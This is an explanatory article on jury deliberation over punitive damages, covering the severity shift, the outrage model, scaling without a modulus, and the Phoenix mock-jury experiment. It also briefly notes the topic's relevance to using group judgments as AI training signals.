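# Jury Deliberation on Punitive Damages and the Severity Shift

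## Punitive damages, mock juries and how a group verdict is compared with its members

Punitive damages are money that the defendant in a civil lawsuit must pay, on top of compensation for the harm, as punishment and to discourage similar conduct. In the United States, a jury usually sets the amount. Its members discuss the case in private and agree on one number. The severity shift is the tendency of that number to exceed the median of the amounts the jurors favored before they talked (the midpoint when those amounts are ranked by size). Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) named the effect in *Deliberating About Dollars*, after an experiment with more than 500 mock juries, which are groups of research participants who judge a simulated case.

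Jury deliberation is a subject in law and psychology, but it also bears on how developers train AI systems. Developers adjust a system to match or maximize a set of judgments or scores, called a training signal. Questions about contested values have no answer key, so some researchers have considered using the verdicts of groups as the signal, hoping that discussion brings out reasons a lone rater would miss.

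### Compensation and punishment

An American civil trial usually has to settle whether the defendant is legally responsible for the harm, which is called liability, and how much money the plaintiff, the party who sued, should receive (Greene, *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials*, 2009). Compensatory damages are meant to return the plaintiff to their position before the injury. They cover economic losses, such as medical expenses and lost income, and often noneconomic harm in the form of pain, disfigurement or distress. Jurors can add up medical bills but have to estimate what pain is worth. They normally consider punitive damages only when they have also awarded compensation.

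In *Cooper Industries v. Leatherman Tool Group* (2001), the Supreme Court wrote that setting compensation is essentially a factual determination, while a punitive award expresses the jury's moral condemnation. Cooper had advertised a new multifunction pocket tool with photographs of a modified version of Leatherman's rival product. The jury awarded Leatherman $50,000 in compensation and $4.5 million in punitive damages, ninety times as much. Sales records and testimony could in principle have shown that the $50,000 figure was wrong, but it is hard to say what evidence could have shown that $4.5 million was less accurate than $1 million or $9 million.

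### Who sets the amount

Most of the world's civil jury trials take place in the United States, where the Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in common-law suits over more than twenty dollars. In most American jurisdictions, the jury first decides the size of a punitive award. Trial and appellate judges then review it, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008). Many states and the courts themselves also limit how large the award can be.

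Nebraska bars punitive damages altogether, and Louisiana, Massachusetts, Washington and New Hampshire allow them only where a statute says so. Kansas and Connecticut divide the decision between jury and judge. Under the Kansas Legislature's *60-3702. Same; trier of fact determines whether damages allowed* (2020), the jury (or the judge, in a trial without one) decides whether the defendant should pay punitive damages, and the court then holds a separate proceeding to set the amount. Counsel Stack's *Kansas Statutes § 60-3702* (2026) describes the same division. According to *Punitive Damages in Connecticut*, the jury there decides only whether the plaintiff qualifies for punitive damages, and the judge calculates the amount from the plaintiff's reasonable litigation costs.

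A research report for the Connecticut General Assembly (2003) found that most states require plaintiffs seeking punitive damages to meet a higher standard of proof than usual. They must present "clear and convincing" evidence, which shows a high probability that their account is true. A minority of states, including Connecticut, require only that the account be more likely true than not.

### What jurors hear, and why no formula settles it

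Before jurors deliberate, the judge reads them instructions on the law. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3940. Punitive Damages* (2025) is a standard text for cases against an individual defendant. Jurors may award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The judge also tells them that "there is no fixed formula for determining the amount of punitive damages," and that they need not award any. If they do, they must consider how reprehensible the conduct was, whether the award bears a reasonable relationship to the harm, and what amount would punish and deter the defendant given his or her finances. To judge reprehensibility, they may consider, among other things, whether the harm was physical, whether the defendant exploited someone financially weak, and whether the conduct involved trickery or a repeated pattern.

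These factors have no assigned weights, and some of them can conflict. A cruel act may have done little harm. Jurors must consider the defendant's wealth, but they may not raise an otherwise appropriate award merely because the defendant is rich. Other states give even less guidance. The U.S. Supreme Court quotes an Alabama instruction that directs jurors to little more than the character and degree of the wrong and the need to prevent similar wrongs. Under Maryland's instruction, the award should deter, be proportionate to the wrongfulness of the conduct and the defendant's ability to pay, and not bankrupt the defendant. Two jurors could agree on every fact, follow any of these instructions faithfully, and still choose amounts that differ by a factor of ten.

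Economists do have a formula. The *Cooper* opinion cites the version that A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell published in 1998, which starts from the thought that some wrongdoers escape. Suppose an act does harm *H*, and the wrongdoer has a probability *p* of being found liable. If a court orders payment of *H* and nothing more, the wrongdoer can expect to pay only *p* × *H* on average, which is less than the harm, and so has too little reason to take care. To bring the expected payment up to *H*, the total bill in the cases that do reach judgment has to be *H*/*p*. Punitive damages are the part above compensation:

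punitive damages = *H* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

If the harm is $100,000 and the chance of being found liable, *p*, is one in four, the formula gives total damages of $400,000, of which $300,000 is punitive. By the same formula, Cooper's punitive award of ninety times the compensation would be right only if *p* were 1 in 91. That is an odd result, because Cooper had shown the photographs at a national trade show that normally drew more than 70,000 people, and Leatherman sued shortly afterwards.

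The Court did not think the jury had attempted any such calculation. It observed that juries do not normally engage in finely tuned deterrence, and that deterrence was only one of four concerns this jury was instructed to consider. Diamond and Salerno point out in *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases* that punitive damages instructions leave out the probability of detection, on which the formula depends. Even with that probability included, the formula has no term for retribution. The Court also quoted the legal scholars Marc Galanter and David Luban, who argue that citizens may reasonably accept some loss of economic efficiency to deter conduct they find morally offensive.

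Experimenters can check a group's estimate of a building's height by measuring the building, but no comparable measurement exists for the proper punishment of a toolmaker. In research on punitive awards, they therefore have to compare verdicts with other verdicts, or with what the jurors thought before they deliberated.

### Mock juries

The law mostly forbids researchers from observing real juries deliberate. Diamond and Salerno recount that an early research project audiotaped several juries deliberating. Someone played one of the tapes at a judicial conference, an uproar followed, and legislation later prohibited recording deliberations in federal courts and most state courts. The main exception is the Arizona Jury Project, whose researchers got permission from the court, the jurors, the lawyers and the parties to videotape 50 civil trials and the jury deliberations.

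Even recordings of jury deliberations would not show what a second jury would have done with the same evidence, since a trial ordinarily has only one jury. They also would not include a figure from each juror before deliberation, since courts do not ask jurors to write one down.

A mock jury can supply both. Researchers recruit participants, present a simulated case, and collect a predeliberation judgment from each person, which is the figure or rating the person gives privately before any discussion. They then put the participants into groups and ask each group to agree on a verdict. Dozens of groups can hear the same case. Researchers can also write two versions of the case that differ in a single detail and randomly assign groups to them. If the verdicts then differ by more than chance would explain, the detail is responsible. Some experiments study only individual mock jurors, which is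 much cheaper but cannot show the effect of deliberation.

This control makes mock juries less realistic. In the most elaborate studies, people on actual jury duty watch a videotaped trial with witnesses, lawyers' arguments and a judge's instructions, and then deliberate. In the simplest, college students read a short summary. Diamond and Salerno say that nobody knows how closely even the elaborate versions mirror real juries, and they warn that a bare summary can mislead if it omits something that would have affected the verdict. Greene adds that a simulated verdict has no real-world consequences, and mock jurors know that no defendant will have to pay.

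### Six jurors, one verdict

Even a researcher who knows every juror's private figure must choose one number to represent the group before discussion, and that choice can reverse the finding. For example, six hypothetical jurors might hear the same case, and each might privately choose a dollar award and rate the defendant's blameworthiness from 0 to 8.

| Juror | Private award | Private blame rating (0 to 8) |
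|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | 4 |
| B | $100,000 | 5 |
| C | $200,000 | 5 |
| D | $400,000 | 6 |
| E | $1,000,000 | 6 |
| F | $10,000,000 | 7 |
| **Median** | **$300,000** | **5.5** |
| **Mean** | **about $1,960,000** | **5.5** |

With an even number of jurors, the median is halfway between the two middle figures, which here are $200,000 and $400,000. The mean is the total divided by six, and most of that total comes from juror F.

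Suppose that the six negotiate and settle on $1 million. Four have gone up, E has not moved, and F has come down by $9 million. The award is more than three times the median of their starting figures, but almost half below the mean. One researcher could therefore report that discussion made this jury harsher and another that it made the jury more lenient, even though they agree about what happened.

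Schkade and colleagues had good reasons to measure the shift against the median. If F had written $100 million instead of $10 million, the mean would have jumped to about $17 million, while the median would have stayed the same. The median is also a natural guess at the result of a simple vote, since as many jurors want to go above it as below it. However, F's figure may reflect a strong conviction or a consideration that the others overlooked, and the median depends only on that figure being in the upper half. A verdict above the median could equally have come from a jury that was swept along by F or from one that listened to F and found the argument good.

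This problem hardly arises in the blame column. Blame is rated on a bounded scale, from 0 to 8, so F could have gone at most one point higher, and a single juror cannot move the mean far from the median. Dollars form an unbounded scale, which starts at zero and has no upper limit. A juror cannot tell from the scale itself whether $1 million is a severe punishment or a mild one.

### The jury that never talks

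A verdict can differ from an individual's judgment simply because it combines several people's opinions. The median of six opinions tends to vary less than a single person's opinion, since one eccentric juror has less effect on it. A researcher who compared deliberating juries with lone individuals might therefore attribute to discussion a steadiness that comes from pooling alone.

One way around this is to use a statistical jury, a group whose members never talk and whose verdict is the median of their private judgments. The six jurors in the table, treated as a statistical jury, would award $300,000. Researchers can compute such a verdict for each real group from the figures its members gave before deliberating. They can also have a computer draw six people at random from a large pool who judged a case alone, and record the median. Repeating the draw thousands of times shows how much verdicts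 would vary from jury to jury without discussion. Any difference beyond that variation in a deliberating jury's verdict may be an effect of the discussion. The statistical jury is only a baseline for comparison, so its $300,000 is not necessarily the just award.

### Shift, spread and bias

People who ask whether deliberation improves verdicts may be asking any of three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

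The first question is whether discussion shifts the verdict up or down from where the members began. The second is whether it increases or reduces spread, or unpredictability, among different juries that hear the same case. Suppose three groups have statistical verdicts of $200,000, $300,000 and $400,000. If discussion takes all three to $600,000, awards have risen and the spread has vanished. If it takes them to $100,000, $300,000 and $900,000, the middle verdict is unchanged, but the award now depends far more on which jury hears the case. If every group doubles its figure, the gap between the highest and the lowest doubles in dollars, but the highest is still twice the lowest, so researchers need to specify whether they are measuring spread in dollars or proportions.

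The third question is whether discussion removes a known bias. Answering it takes a different kind of experiment, in which researchers vary something that should not affect the verdict and check whether it does. Diamond and Salerno describe one by Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos, who wrote three versions of a product-liability case. In the first, the court admitted a potentially biasing piece of evidence. In the second, the reader learned of the evidence but also learned that it was inadmissible. In the third, the evidence never appeared. Someone who follows the law should decide the second and third versions alike, so any difference between their verdicts measures the bias, even though nobody knows the correct verdict.

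Researchers studying deliberation would measure that gap among both individuals and juries. Suppose the median individual awards $200,000 without the forbidden evidence and $300,000 with it. If juries award $400,000 and $600,000, discussion has doubled the awards and left the bias at 50 percent. If they award $400,000 in both versions, discussion has still raised the awards but has removed the bias. A severity shift is therefore not evidence that deliberation fails to correct jurors' biases, and a finding that it does correct them would not show that the shift is harmless.

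## Experiments on individuals: agreement about blame, disagreement about dollars

The experiments on deliberating juries grew out of earlier experiments on individuals. In *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) gave short written accounts of injury cases to 899 jury-eligible residents of Travis County, Texas. People who read the same case largely agreed on how badly the company had behaved and how severely it should be punished, but the amounts they wanted it to pay varied enormously.

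### Three ways to answer the same question

The researchers wrote 28 short cases, some of which differed only in a detail such as the size of the company. In every case, a firm already had to compensate someone its product had injured, leaving only the question of punishment. Each participant read ten cases and used only one of three scales. Some rated how outrageous the firm's behavior was, on a seven-point scale from "completely acceptable" to "absolutely outrageous." Others rated how severely to punish the firm, also on seven points. The rest gave an amount of punitive damages in dollars. On average, 107 people answered each question about each case.

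With that many answers per case, the three scales put the cases in much the same order. *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) reports rank correlations of 0.92 between average punishment ratings and median dollar awards, 0.86 between outrage and punishment, and 0.80 between outrage and dollars, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

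Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) report in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* that men and women, rich and poor, old and young, people with more and less education, and white, Hispanic and African-American participants also tended to rank the cases alike. They add that this agreement is between group averages, and that judgments within each group still varied, especially in dollars. Sunstein's later overview, *The outrage heuristic* (2024), describes statistical juries that the researchers assembled by computer to be all male, all female, all rich, all poor and so on. These juries did not disagree substantially on the rating scales.

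To measure how much individuals agreed, the researchers divided the variation in their answers into three parts: differences among the cases, some people's tendency to give higher answers than others across all cases, and noise. If everyone had agreed on every case, differences among the cases would have accounted for all of the variation. The table shows the share they did account for.

| Scale | Original answers | Each person's answers converted to ranks |
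|---|---|---|
| Outrage rating | 29% | 42% |
| Punishment rating | 49% | 58% |
| Dollar award | 6% | 51% |

The facts of the case explained only 6 percent of the differences among dollar answers. For the second column, the researchers discarded the amounts and kept only each person's ranking of their ten cases. The figure for dollars rose to 51 percent, higher than the figure for outrage and not far below the one for punishment. Two people might have written $50,000 and $5 million for the same case, but they mostly agreed on which of two companies deserved the larger penalty.

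A court cannot use that agreement, because a real jury hears one case and has no other awards to rank its own against. Kahneman and colleagues simulated twelve-person juries from the individual answers and found that the average rank correlation between the dollar awards of different juries was 0.42, which they considered unacceptably low. Pooling twelve opinions had not removed the disagreement. In Sunstein's illustration, a group that rates the misconduct at four out of six might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million, and a group that rates it at six might award $1 million, $10 million or $100 million, so a company could pay ten times as much for the lesser wrong.

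### From outrage to an amount

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein explained these results with what they called the outrage model, which breaks an award into three steps. First, a juror feels some degree of outrage at the defendant's behavior. The outrage and the harm done then determine how strongly the juror wants to punish. Finally, the juror has to express that wish on the scale the court supplies, which may be a rating, a number of dollars or, in a criminal case, years in prison.

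The researchers tested the steps by changing one detail of a case at a time. Changing the seriousness of the injury did not affect ratings of outrage, which suggests that people could judge how reckless a company had been without considering the result. But punishment ratings and dollar awards rose with the harm, much as the law punishes murder more severely than attempted murder. The researchers also varied the company's size, for example by giving its annual profits as $10–20 million or $100–200 million. Size had no effect on outrage or on the intended severity of punishment, but the larger firm had to pay substantially more. This makes sense because a sum that would badly hurt a small firm may have little effect on a large one. It also suggests that size matters only at the last step, when jurors turn severity into money.

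Sunstein and colleagues later condensed the model into a formula:

punitive award = outrageousness of behavior × severity of harm × translation factor

The translation factor is the number of dollars that a person attaches to a given amount of punitive intent. Because the formula multiplies its terms, doubling the outrageousness of an act doubles the award, and conduct that provokes no outrage leads to no punishment, however bad the result. The formula predicted the awards in the 28 cases quite accurately. A separate small group of Princeton students rated the harm in each case without learning how the injury had happened, so their opinion of the company could not have affected their ratings. But the formula was fitted to typical awards for each case, so its accuracy is little evidence about whether any single juror multiplies two feelings together.

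This formula leaves out the probability that a wrongdoer escapes, which is central to the economists' formula for deterrence. Sunstein describes two experiments that tested whether people take that probability into account. In one, different people read the same case with different probabilities of detection, and their awards did not vary with the probability, even when the researchers drew explicit attention to it. In the other, a strong majority disapproved of judges who reduced penalties because detection was likely, and of officials who raised penalties because it was unlikely. Ordinary punishment judgments seem to be retributive, so an economist and a typical juror might disagree about what the same award was supposed to measure.

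### Scaling without a modulus

In the model, most of the disagreement arises when people translate their judgments into dollars. To explain why they do this so badly, Kahneman and his coauthors drew on psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a sensation depends on a physical quantity such as the intensity of a light.

In a typical experiment, people hear a series of tones and assign each one a number for its loudness. The experimenter usually begins by playing a standard tone and giving it a number, called the modulus. If the modulus is 10, a tone that seems twice as loud gets 20. Without a modulus, listeners still rate the tones in an orderly way, but each one invents a private unit. One listener may call two tones 10 and 2 while another calls them 40 and 8. Both judge the first tone to be five times as loud as the second. Their numbers differ by a factor of four because they use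 different units, which doesn't imply that they hear the tones differently.

Jurors who set punitive damages are like listeners without a standard tone, because the dollar scale has no upper limit and the judge gives them no reference point. Suppose three jurors, P, Q and R, read about three companies and agree on how much punishment each deserves, rating them 1, 3 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 6. P equates one point of punishment with $50,000, Q with $150,000 and R with $500,000.

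| Case | Shared rating | P's award | Q's award | R's award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Serious | 3 | $150,000 | $450,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Extreme | 6 | $300,000 | $900,000 | $3,000,000 |

R awards ten times as much as P in every row, although they have no moral disagreement. If the mild case goes to a jury mostly of people like R and the extreme case to a jury of people like P, the mild offender will pay $500,000 and the extreme one $300,000. A modulus would fix this. If the judge announced that a case rated 3 is worth $450,000, and the jurors all accepted it, they would give identical awards in every case.

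The example also shows why ranks recovered so much agreement in the Austin data. Ranking P's awards and R's awards gives the same order, because multiplying all of a person's numbers by ten does not rearrange them. Taking logarithms helps for a similar reason. If *u* is a juror's private unit and *s* is the severity that everyone agrees on, then

log(award) = log(*u* × *s*) = log *u* + log *s*

so the private unit becomes a constant added to each of that juror's answers, and it no longer stretches the gaps between them. After this conversion, the share of variation that the cases explained in the Austin awards rose from 6 to 42 percent.

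Other features of the data fit the comparison. When people use an unbounded scale in the laboratory, the spread of each person's numbers is roughly proportional to their average. In the Austin study, the correlation between a person's average award and the spread of his or her awards was 0.90. The awards also had a long tail of very large amounts, as loudness judgments do in experiments without a standard tone. Kahneman and Ritov had earlier found a similar pattern outside the jury setting, when they asked visitors at a San Francisco science museum about 37 public issues, mostly environmental. Differences among the issues explained 4 percent of the variation in how much money people said they would contribute, compared with 8 to 16 percent of the variation in three kinds of rating. Once the researchers converted the answers to ranks, the money answers were nearly as informative as the ratings.

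### Different units or different opinions

Someone who gives large numbers to every tone probably does not hear better than other people, but someone who gives large awards in every case may really believe that companies should pay more. Converting the awards to ranks removes differences in that belief along with differences in the arbitrary units people use, so we cannot tell which of the two accounts for the improvement from 6 to 51 percent.

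Kahneman and colleagues looked for signs of real differences in opinion and found few. A person's average award was not significantly related to demographic characteristics, or to how much importance they said they attached to malice or to the plaintiff's injuries. Dollar answers also move easily toward a figure people have just heard, such as the amount the plaintiff asks for, which would be surprising if the answers reflected firm convictions. Still, the failure to find a correlate is weak evidence that the differences are arbitrary, since the questionnaire may not have covered the attitude that matters. The researchers concluded that they lacked the data to say how much of the variability was arbitrary and how much was meaningful.

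Valerie Hans, a legal scholar, and Valerie Reyna, a psychologist, proposed a different account of the translation step in *To Dollars from Sense* (2011). They assume that people reason mostly with the gist of information, its rough meaning, and much less with exact values. In their model, a juror first decides whether the case calls for damages, then whether the amount should be low, medium or high, and only then looks for a number that fits. One juror who wants a high award might write $1 million because that sounds like a lot of money, while another who has been thinking about corporate profits might write $50 million for the same reason.

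In the outrage model, each juror has a finely graded feeling and a private unit that stays the same from case to case. If that is right, the ratio between one person's awards in two cases reflects the ratio of punitive intent, so R, whose awards differed threefold between the mild and the serious case, wanted to punish the serious one three times as much. In the gist account, the juror has only a few rough categories, and the award depends on which sums happen to seem large or small at the time, so the ratio may mean very little. Averages over a hundred people cannot easily separate the two accounts, because many people's rough categories, with different boundaries, average out to a smooth ordering of cases.

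Reyna, Hans and colleagues tested their gist model in *The Gist of Juries* (2015) by varying the numbers that mock jurors saw before choosing an award. Even arbitrary amounts had some influence, but the effects were most consistent when the context made clear whether an amount was large or small, as the model predicts. The experiment does not rule out the outrage model, because its defenders could argue that a number with a clear meaning is a modulus. Hans and Reyna also focused mainly on compensation, and jurors may choose punitive awards somewhat differently.

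### Cases judged alone and side by side

The ratings also depend on a hidden reference point, although they look like the reliable part of the process. Most people call an eagle large and a cabin small, even though any cabin is much bigger than any eagle, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. Sunstein and colleagues suspected that jurors judge wrongdoing the same way, comparing a fraud with other frauds and a careless injury with other injuries, without noticing that one category is worse than the other.

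They tested this with 1,035 jury-eligible residents of Travis County. Each participant first judged one case alone, either a physical injury or a financial loss, and then judged a case of the other type after comparing the two. In one pair, one case involved a child who needed hospital treatment after a childproof safety cap failed, and the other involved a company that sold repainted cars as new. A second pair matched a surgeon who ignored safety rules with a distributor who broke a contract, and a third matched a defective steering system with a trustee who manipulated a trust. Every defendant was a large company with annual profits of about $150 million, and every plaintiff had already received $500,000 in compensation.

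The median punitive award, averaged over the three injury cases, was $1 million when people judged an injury case alone and $2.25 million when they judged it alongside a financial case. Awards for financial harm did not change significantly. A third of the participants rated deserved punishment instead of setting dollar awards, and their ratings showed a very similar pattern. In an earlier study of 114 people, the order of the awards reversed. Participants who saw only one case awarded a median of $5 million for a business fraud and $2 million for an injury to a child. Among those who judged both together, 75 percent gave the injury the larger award, and the medians were $2.5 million for the injury and $500,000 for the fraud. But compensation in that study was $10 million for the fraud and only $500,000 for the injury, and the $10 million figure may have raised the fraud award when people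 saw that case alone. The larger experiment kept compensation equal throughout, so it is better evidence that comparison itself changes the judgment.

It is less clear which of the two judgments a court should trust. Sunstein and colleagues prefer the comparative one, arguing that people generally have more confidence in a judgment made in a wider context. But comparing cases also led participants to think about the difference between physical and financial harm, and pairing the injury case with a different one might have moved the award in another direction. The researchers grant that people may have no consistent set of moral preferences for a better method to uncover. They also suspect that social groups disagree more about how to rank whole categories of cases than about how to rank cases within a category. Members of a minority might rank racial discrimination higher than other people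 do, for example, and stockholders might do the same with securities fraud. The strong agreement in the Austin study concerned injuries caused by products, and it need not extend to comparisons of injury with fraud, libel or discrimination.

### Converting ratings into dollars

If jurors agree about how severe a punishment should be but disagree about the dollar amount, one remedy is to stop asking them for dollar amounts. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade explored this idea for a legal audience in *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1998). A jury would rate how severe the punishment should be, and a formula would convert the rating into dollars. A legislature or an agency could set the formula, or it could come from a survey in which a large sample of citizens assigned dollar amounts to cases of known severity. The typical amount at each severity level would then become the official one.

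Converting juries' punishment ratings to dollars with a fixed table would probably make awards much more consistent. Differences among the Austin cases explained 49 percent of the variation in punishment ratings, about eight times the share for dollar awards, and the table would add no new disagreement because juries that gave the same rating would award the same amount. Some disagreement would remain, since about half of the variation in individual ratings had nothing to do with the case, but pooling six or twelve ratings would reduce it.

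The formula cannot determine the right amount. Suppose one state sets the award for a rating of 3 at $450,000 and its neighbor sets it at $4.5 million. Juries in the two states would be equally consistent, so measuring their agreement could not show which state had chosen better. The jury only rates the case, while whoever writes the table decides how much money each rating is worth, which is most of what defendants and plaintiffs care about. Bavli and Mozer, in *The Effects of Comparable-Case Guidance on Awards for Pain and Suffering*, note that critics make the same complaint about fixed damages schedules in general, that they replace the jury's discretion with that of a court or legislature that never heard the case.

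A survey would let the public set the amounts, but respondents would have to answer the same dollar question that jurors answer so erratically. A large sample would give a stable median, but a different example in the instructions could raise or lower everyone's answers, and the median with them. Kahneman and colleagues argued in 1999 that the evidence hardly justified relying on the absolute values of dollar judgments, and their argument applies as much to survey answers used in a formula as to a jury's answers.

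The people who write the formula would also have to make some decisions that jurors now make without being told to. Company size had no effect on the Austin ratings but a large effect on the dollar awards, so without a separate term for wealth, a small firm and a large one with the same rating would pay the same amount. If a rating of 5 for fraud means "bad for a fraud" and a rating of 5 for an injury means "bad for an injury," a single table would treat the two as equally wrong. Separate tables would solve that problem, but officials would have to rank fraud against injury to write them.

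### Telling jurors about past awards

A milder remedy leaves the amount to the jury but tells jurors what other juries have awarded in similar cases, which gives them something like a modulus. Michael Saks and colleagues tested several versions in *Reducing Variability in Civil Jury Awards* (1997), an experiment on compensation for pain and suffering. According to Bavli and Mozer's summary, awards varied less when people saw a range of past awards, an average with a range, or a few example awards, and the typical amount changed little or not at all. A legal cap, which many legislatures have adopted, did poorly and in some cases made awards larger and more variable.

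Saks and colleagues had chosen past awards that suited the case. Critics of the idea worry about what happens when a court chooses badly, because a misleading set of examples might make juries agree on the wrong amount. Bavli and Mozer designed their own experiment around this objection. They judged accuracy by a standard statistical measure:

average squared error = variance + bias²

Here variance is the spread of awards around their average, and bias is the distance between that average and the correct award. They illustrate the trade-off with a case in which the correct award is $100,000. Four juries that award $0, $50,000, $150,000 and $200,000 are right on average, but the square root of their average squared error is about $79,000. Four juries that award $90,000, $93,000, $97,000 and $100,000 are $5,000 too low on average, but their error by the same measure is only about $6,300. On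 this view, a little bias is worth accepting for a large reduction in variance.

About 5,500 people took part online in the main experiment. In the punitive damages version, each read a paragraph about a carmaker that had concealed an airbag defect and a driver who suffered a brain injury when the airbags failed. A control group chose an award without further information. The others also saw previous awards in similar cases, given as an average, a range or a list of five, and were told they could use or ignore the information.

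Bavli and Mozer took the figures from a pilot study of 400 people, whose answers show that the facts alone gave them little guidance. The median punitive award was $1 million, but the 15th percentile was $10,000 and the 85th was $10 million, so even without the most extreme 30 percent of answers, the highest award was a thousand times the lowest. The experimenters showed some participants past awards centered on the pilot median. They showed others past awards that averaged $100,000, a tenth of the median, to imitate a court that had picked the wrong cases.

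Information about past awards substantially reduced the spread. It could also pull awards toward the past figures, as the critics had feared, but Bavli and Mozer found that this distortion was small compared with the gain in consistency, even when they had chosen misleading figures. Participants' written explanations suggested that some had also thought about the amount more analytically. However, they each read a few paragraphs for 20 or 30 cents and never had to defend a number to anyone else. In a jury room, one member might argue that the past awards were far too low.

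Measuring accuracy also requires a correct award to compare against, and Bavli and Mozer used the typical award of people who had received no guidance. They point out that their conclusion does not require this amount to be correct, only the assumption that spread is bad and that moving the typical award is bad too. This is a reasonable way to test whether guidance itself does harm, but it takes the present level of awards as the standard. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld had objected in 1995 that if past awards were arbitrary, giving them to new juries would treat like cases alike only in the sense that all of them received inappropriate awards.

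## The experiment with 509 deliberating juries

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman had 3,048 jury-eligible residents of Phoenix, Arizona, deliberate in 509 small juries. They wanted to find out what happens when people have to persuade one another of a damages amount instead of filling in a questionnaire alone. They circulated a draft of the paper, *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, in September 1999 and published the final version, *Deliberating About Dollars*, the next year. Both versions describe the same experiment, but the authors changed their interpretation of part of the results.

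### The procedure

A survey firm recruited and paid the participants, and Exxon supported the research. The researchers first tried the procedure on 29 juries and then ran 480 more. They made only minor adjustments in between, so they analyzed all 509 together. Each jury had six members, except for six juries that had five because too few people turned up.

Each jury considered a single case, in four steps:

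1. The participants watched a video of a professional actor reading the case and the instructions aloud, and read the same text themselves. Each then privately recorded either an amount of punitive damages or a punishment rating.
2. The jury had 30 minutes to agree unanimously on a verdict of the same type.
3. Each juror privately judged the same case again on the other scale.
4. The jury deliberated again to reach a unanimous verdict on that scale.

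The rating scale ran from 0 (no punishment) through 4 ("substantial") to 8 ("extremely severe"). The dollar question asked what amount, "if any," the defendant should pay as punishment and to deter others. The researchers randomly chose which scale each jury used first.

This design yields a private judgment from every juror and a verdict from every jury, on both scales, for the same facts. Its weakness is that jurors made their second private judgment after discussing the case. In juries that began with ratings, a juror who wrote down $2 million may have been influenced by what the others had said about punishment. The researchers found no significant differences between the two orders and combined the data. If the earlier discussion had raised some of the private dollar figures, the experiment would understate the total effect of talking, because those jurors would have started from higher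 figures.

### The cases

All fifteen cases involved a personal injury. Ten were longer versions of cases from the Austin study, and five were new. In each case, the company had annual profits of $100–200 million and had already been ordered to pay $200,000 in compensation. Differences between juries hearing the same case therefore could not come from differences in the facts, the company's size or the compensation.

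One case concerned Joan Glover, a five-year-old who swallowed most of a bottle of allergy medicine. The bottle had a faulty childproof cap. She spent three weeks in the hospital, and the overdose permanently weakened her respiratory system. The manufacturer's caps generally worked but failed much more often than any others in the industry. In an internal memo, someone at the company had called the federal rule requiring better caps stupid and a waste of money, and noted that the penalties for breaking it were mild. An official at the Food and Drug Administration had also warned an executive that the company was on shaky ground.

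The case ends with a paragraph of argument from each side. The Glovers' lawyer asks for a high award to punish "reckless corporate greed." The company's lawyer replies that the cap worked in most cases, that the official's warning was only verbal, and that the cap may not have broken the rule. Neither lawyer names an amount, and the only sums in the text are the $200,000 in compensation and the company's profits. A juror might start from the compensation and think of $200,000, or decide that 1 percent of a year's profits was fair and arrive at $1 million to $2 million.

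Sunstein, Hastie, Payne and colleagues (2002) reprinted the study in *Punitive Damages* with less detail about the cases. Feigenson (2003) complained in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* that the book describes each case in a single sentence.

### Juries that could not agree

Within the time limit, 461 juries (91 percent) agreed on a rating and 416 (82 percent) agreed on a dollar amount. The researchers treated the rest as hung. Nearly twice as many juries hung on dollars (93) as on ratings (48), even though two jurors could compromise on any dollar amount between their figures.

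The main analysis covers the 401 juries that reached both verdicts and leaves out about a fifth of the sample. The results looked much the same when the researchers added every verdict they had, but this doesn't show what the hung juries would have awarded with more time. If most of the hung juries disagreed strongly at the start, the remaining juries might give a misleading picture of deliberation. This is less of a worry because Sunstein reports that juries whose members began far apart shifted no more and no less than juries whose members began close together.

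### Whether to award anything

A jury setting punitive damages has to decide whether the company should pay anything and, if so, how much. Discussion affected these two decisions very differently.

Juries usually followed the private preference of most of their members on whether to award anything. They made an award 98 percent of the time when a majority had written an amount above zero, 45 percent when members were evenly divided, and 4 percent when a majority had written zero. A vote before the discussion would have predicted nearly every outcome except those of the divided juries.

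Jurors did not always punish a company that had caused an injury. In three of the fifteen cases, the median private award and the median jury verdict were both zero. In these cases, a shopper fell when an escalator suddenly stopped, an elderly woman hurt her back using an exercise video, and a small child's pajamas caught fire while the child was playing with matches.

When at least four of six jurors write zero, their median is zero. A jury that awards nothing has overruled the minority but not shifted from its median. The severity shift therefore mainly concerns juries that had decided to make an award, where discussion did much more than confirm the majority's view.

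### Ratings moved in both directions

The table gives results from the 1999 draft for eight of the cases. The individual figures summarize the private judgments of everyone who heard the case, and the jury figures summarize the verdicts.

| Case | Mean rating, individuals | Mean rating, juries | Median award, individuals | Median award, juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molten sulphur container fails, injuring a seaman | 5.52 | 5.83 | $1,500,000 | $10,000,000 |
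| Drunk security guard shoots a circus patron in the arm | 5.37 | 5.75 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Child swallows allergy medicine | 5.15 | 5.28 | $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Motorcycle brakes fail, injuring the driver | 4.82 | 5.27 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Train hits a car at a crossing | 4.05 | 4.18 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Baldness cure damages a man's skin | 2.71 | 2.48 | $75,000 | $100,000 |
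| Radiation from a computer monitor makes a secretary ill | 2.56 | 1.93 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Escalator stops suddenly, and a shopper falls | 1.36 | 1.13 | $0 | $0 |

Juries gave higher ratings than individuals in the five more serious cases and lower ratings in the three milder ones. The same pattern held across all fifteen cases, with ratings rising in ten and falling in five. According to Sunstein, a jury's rating was typically above its members' median when that median was 4 or more, near the middle of the scale, and below it when the median was under 4. Discussion made juries harsher toward companies their members already considered serious wrongdoers and more lenient toward the others.

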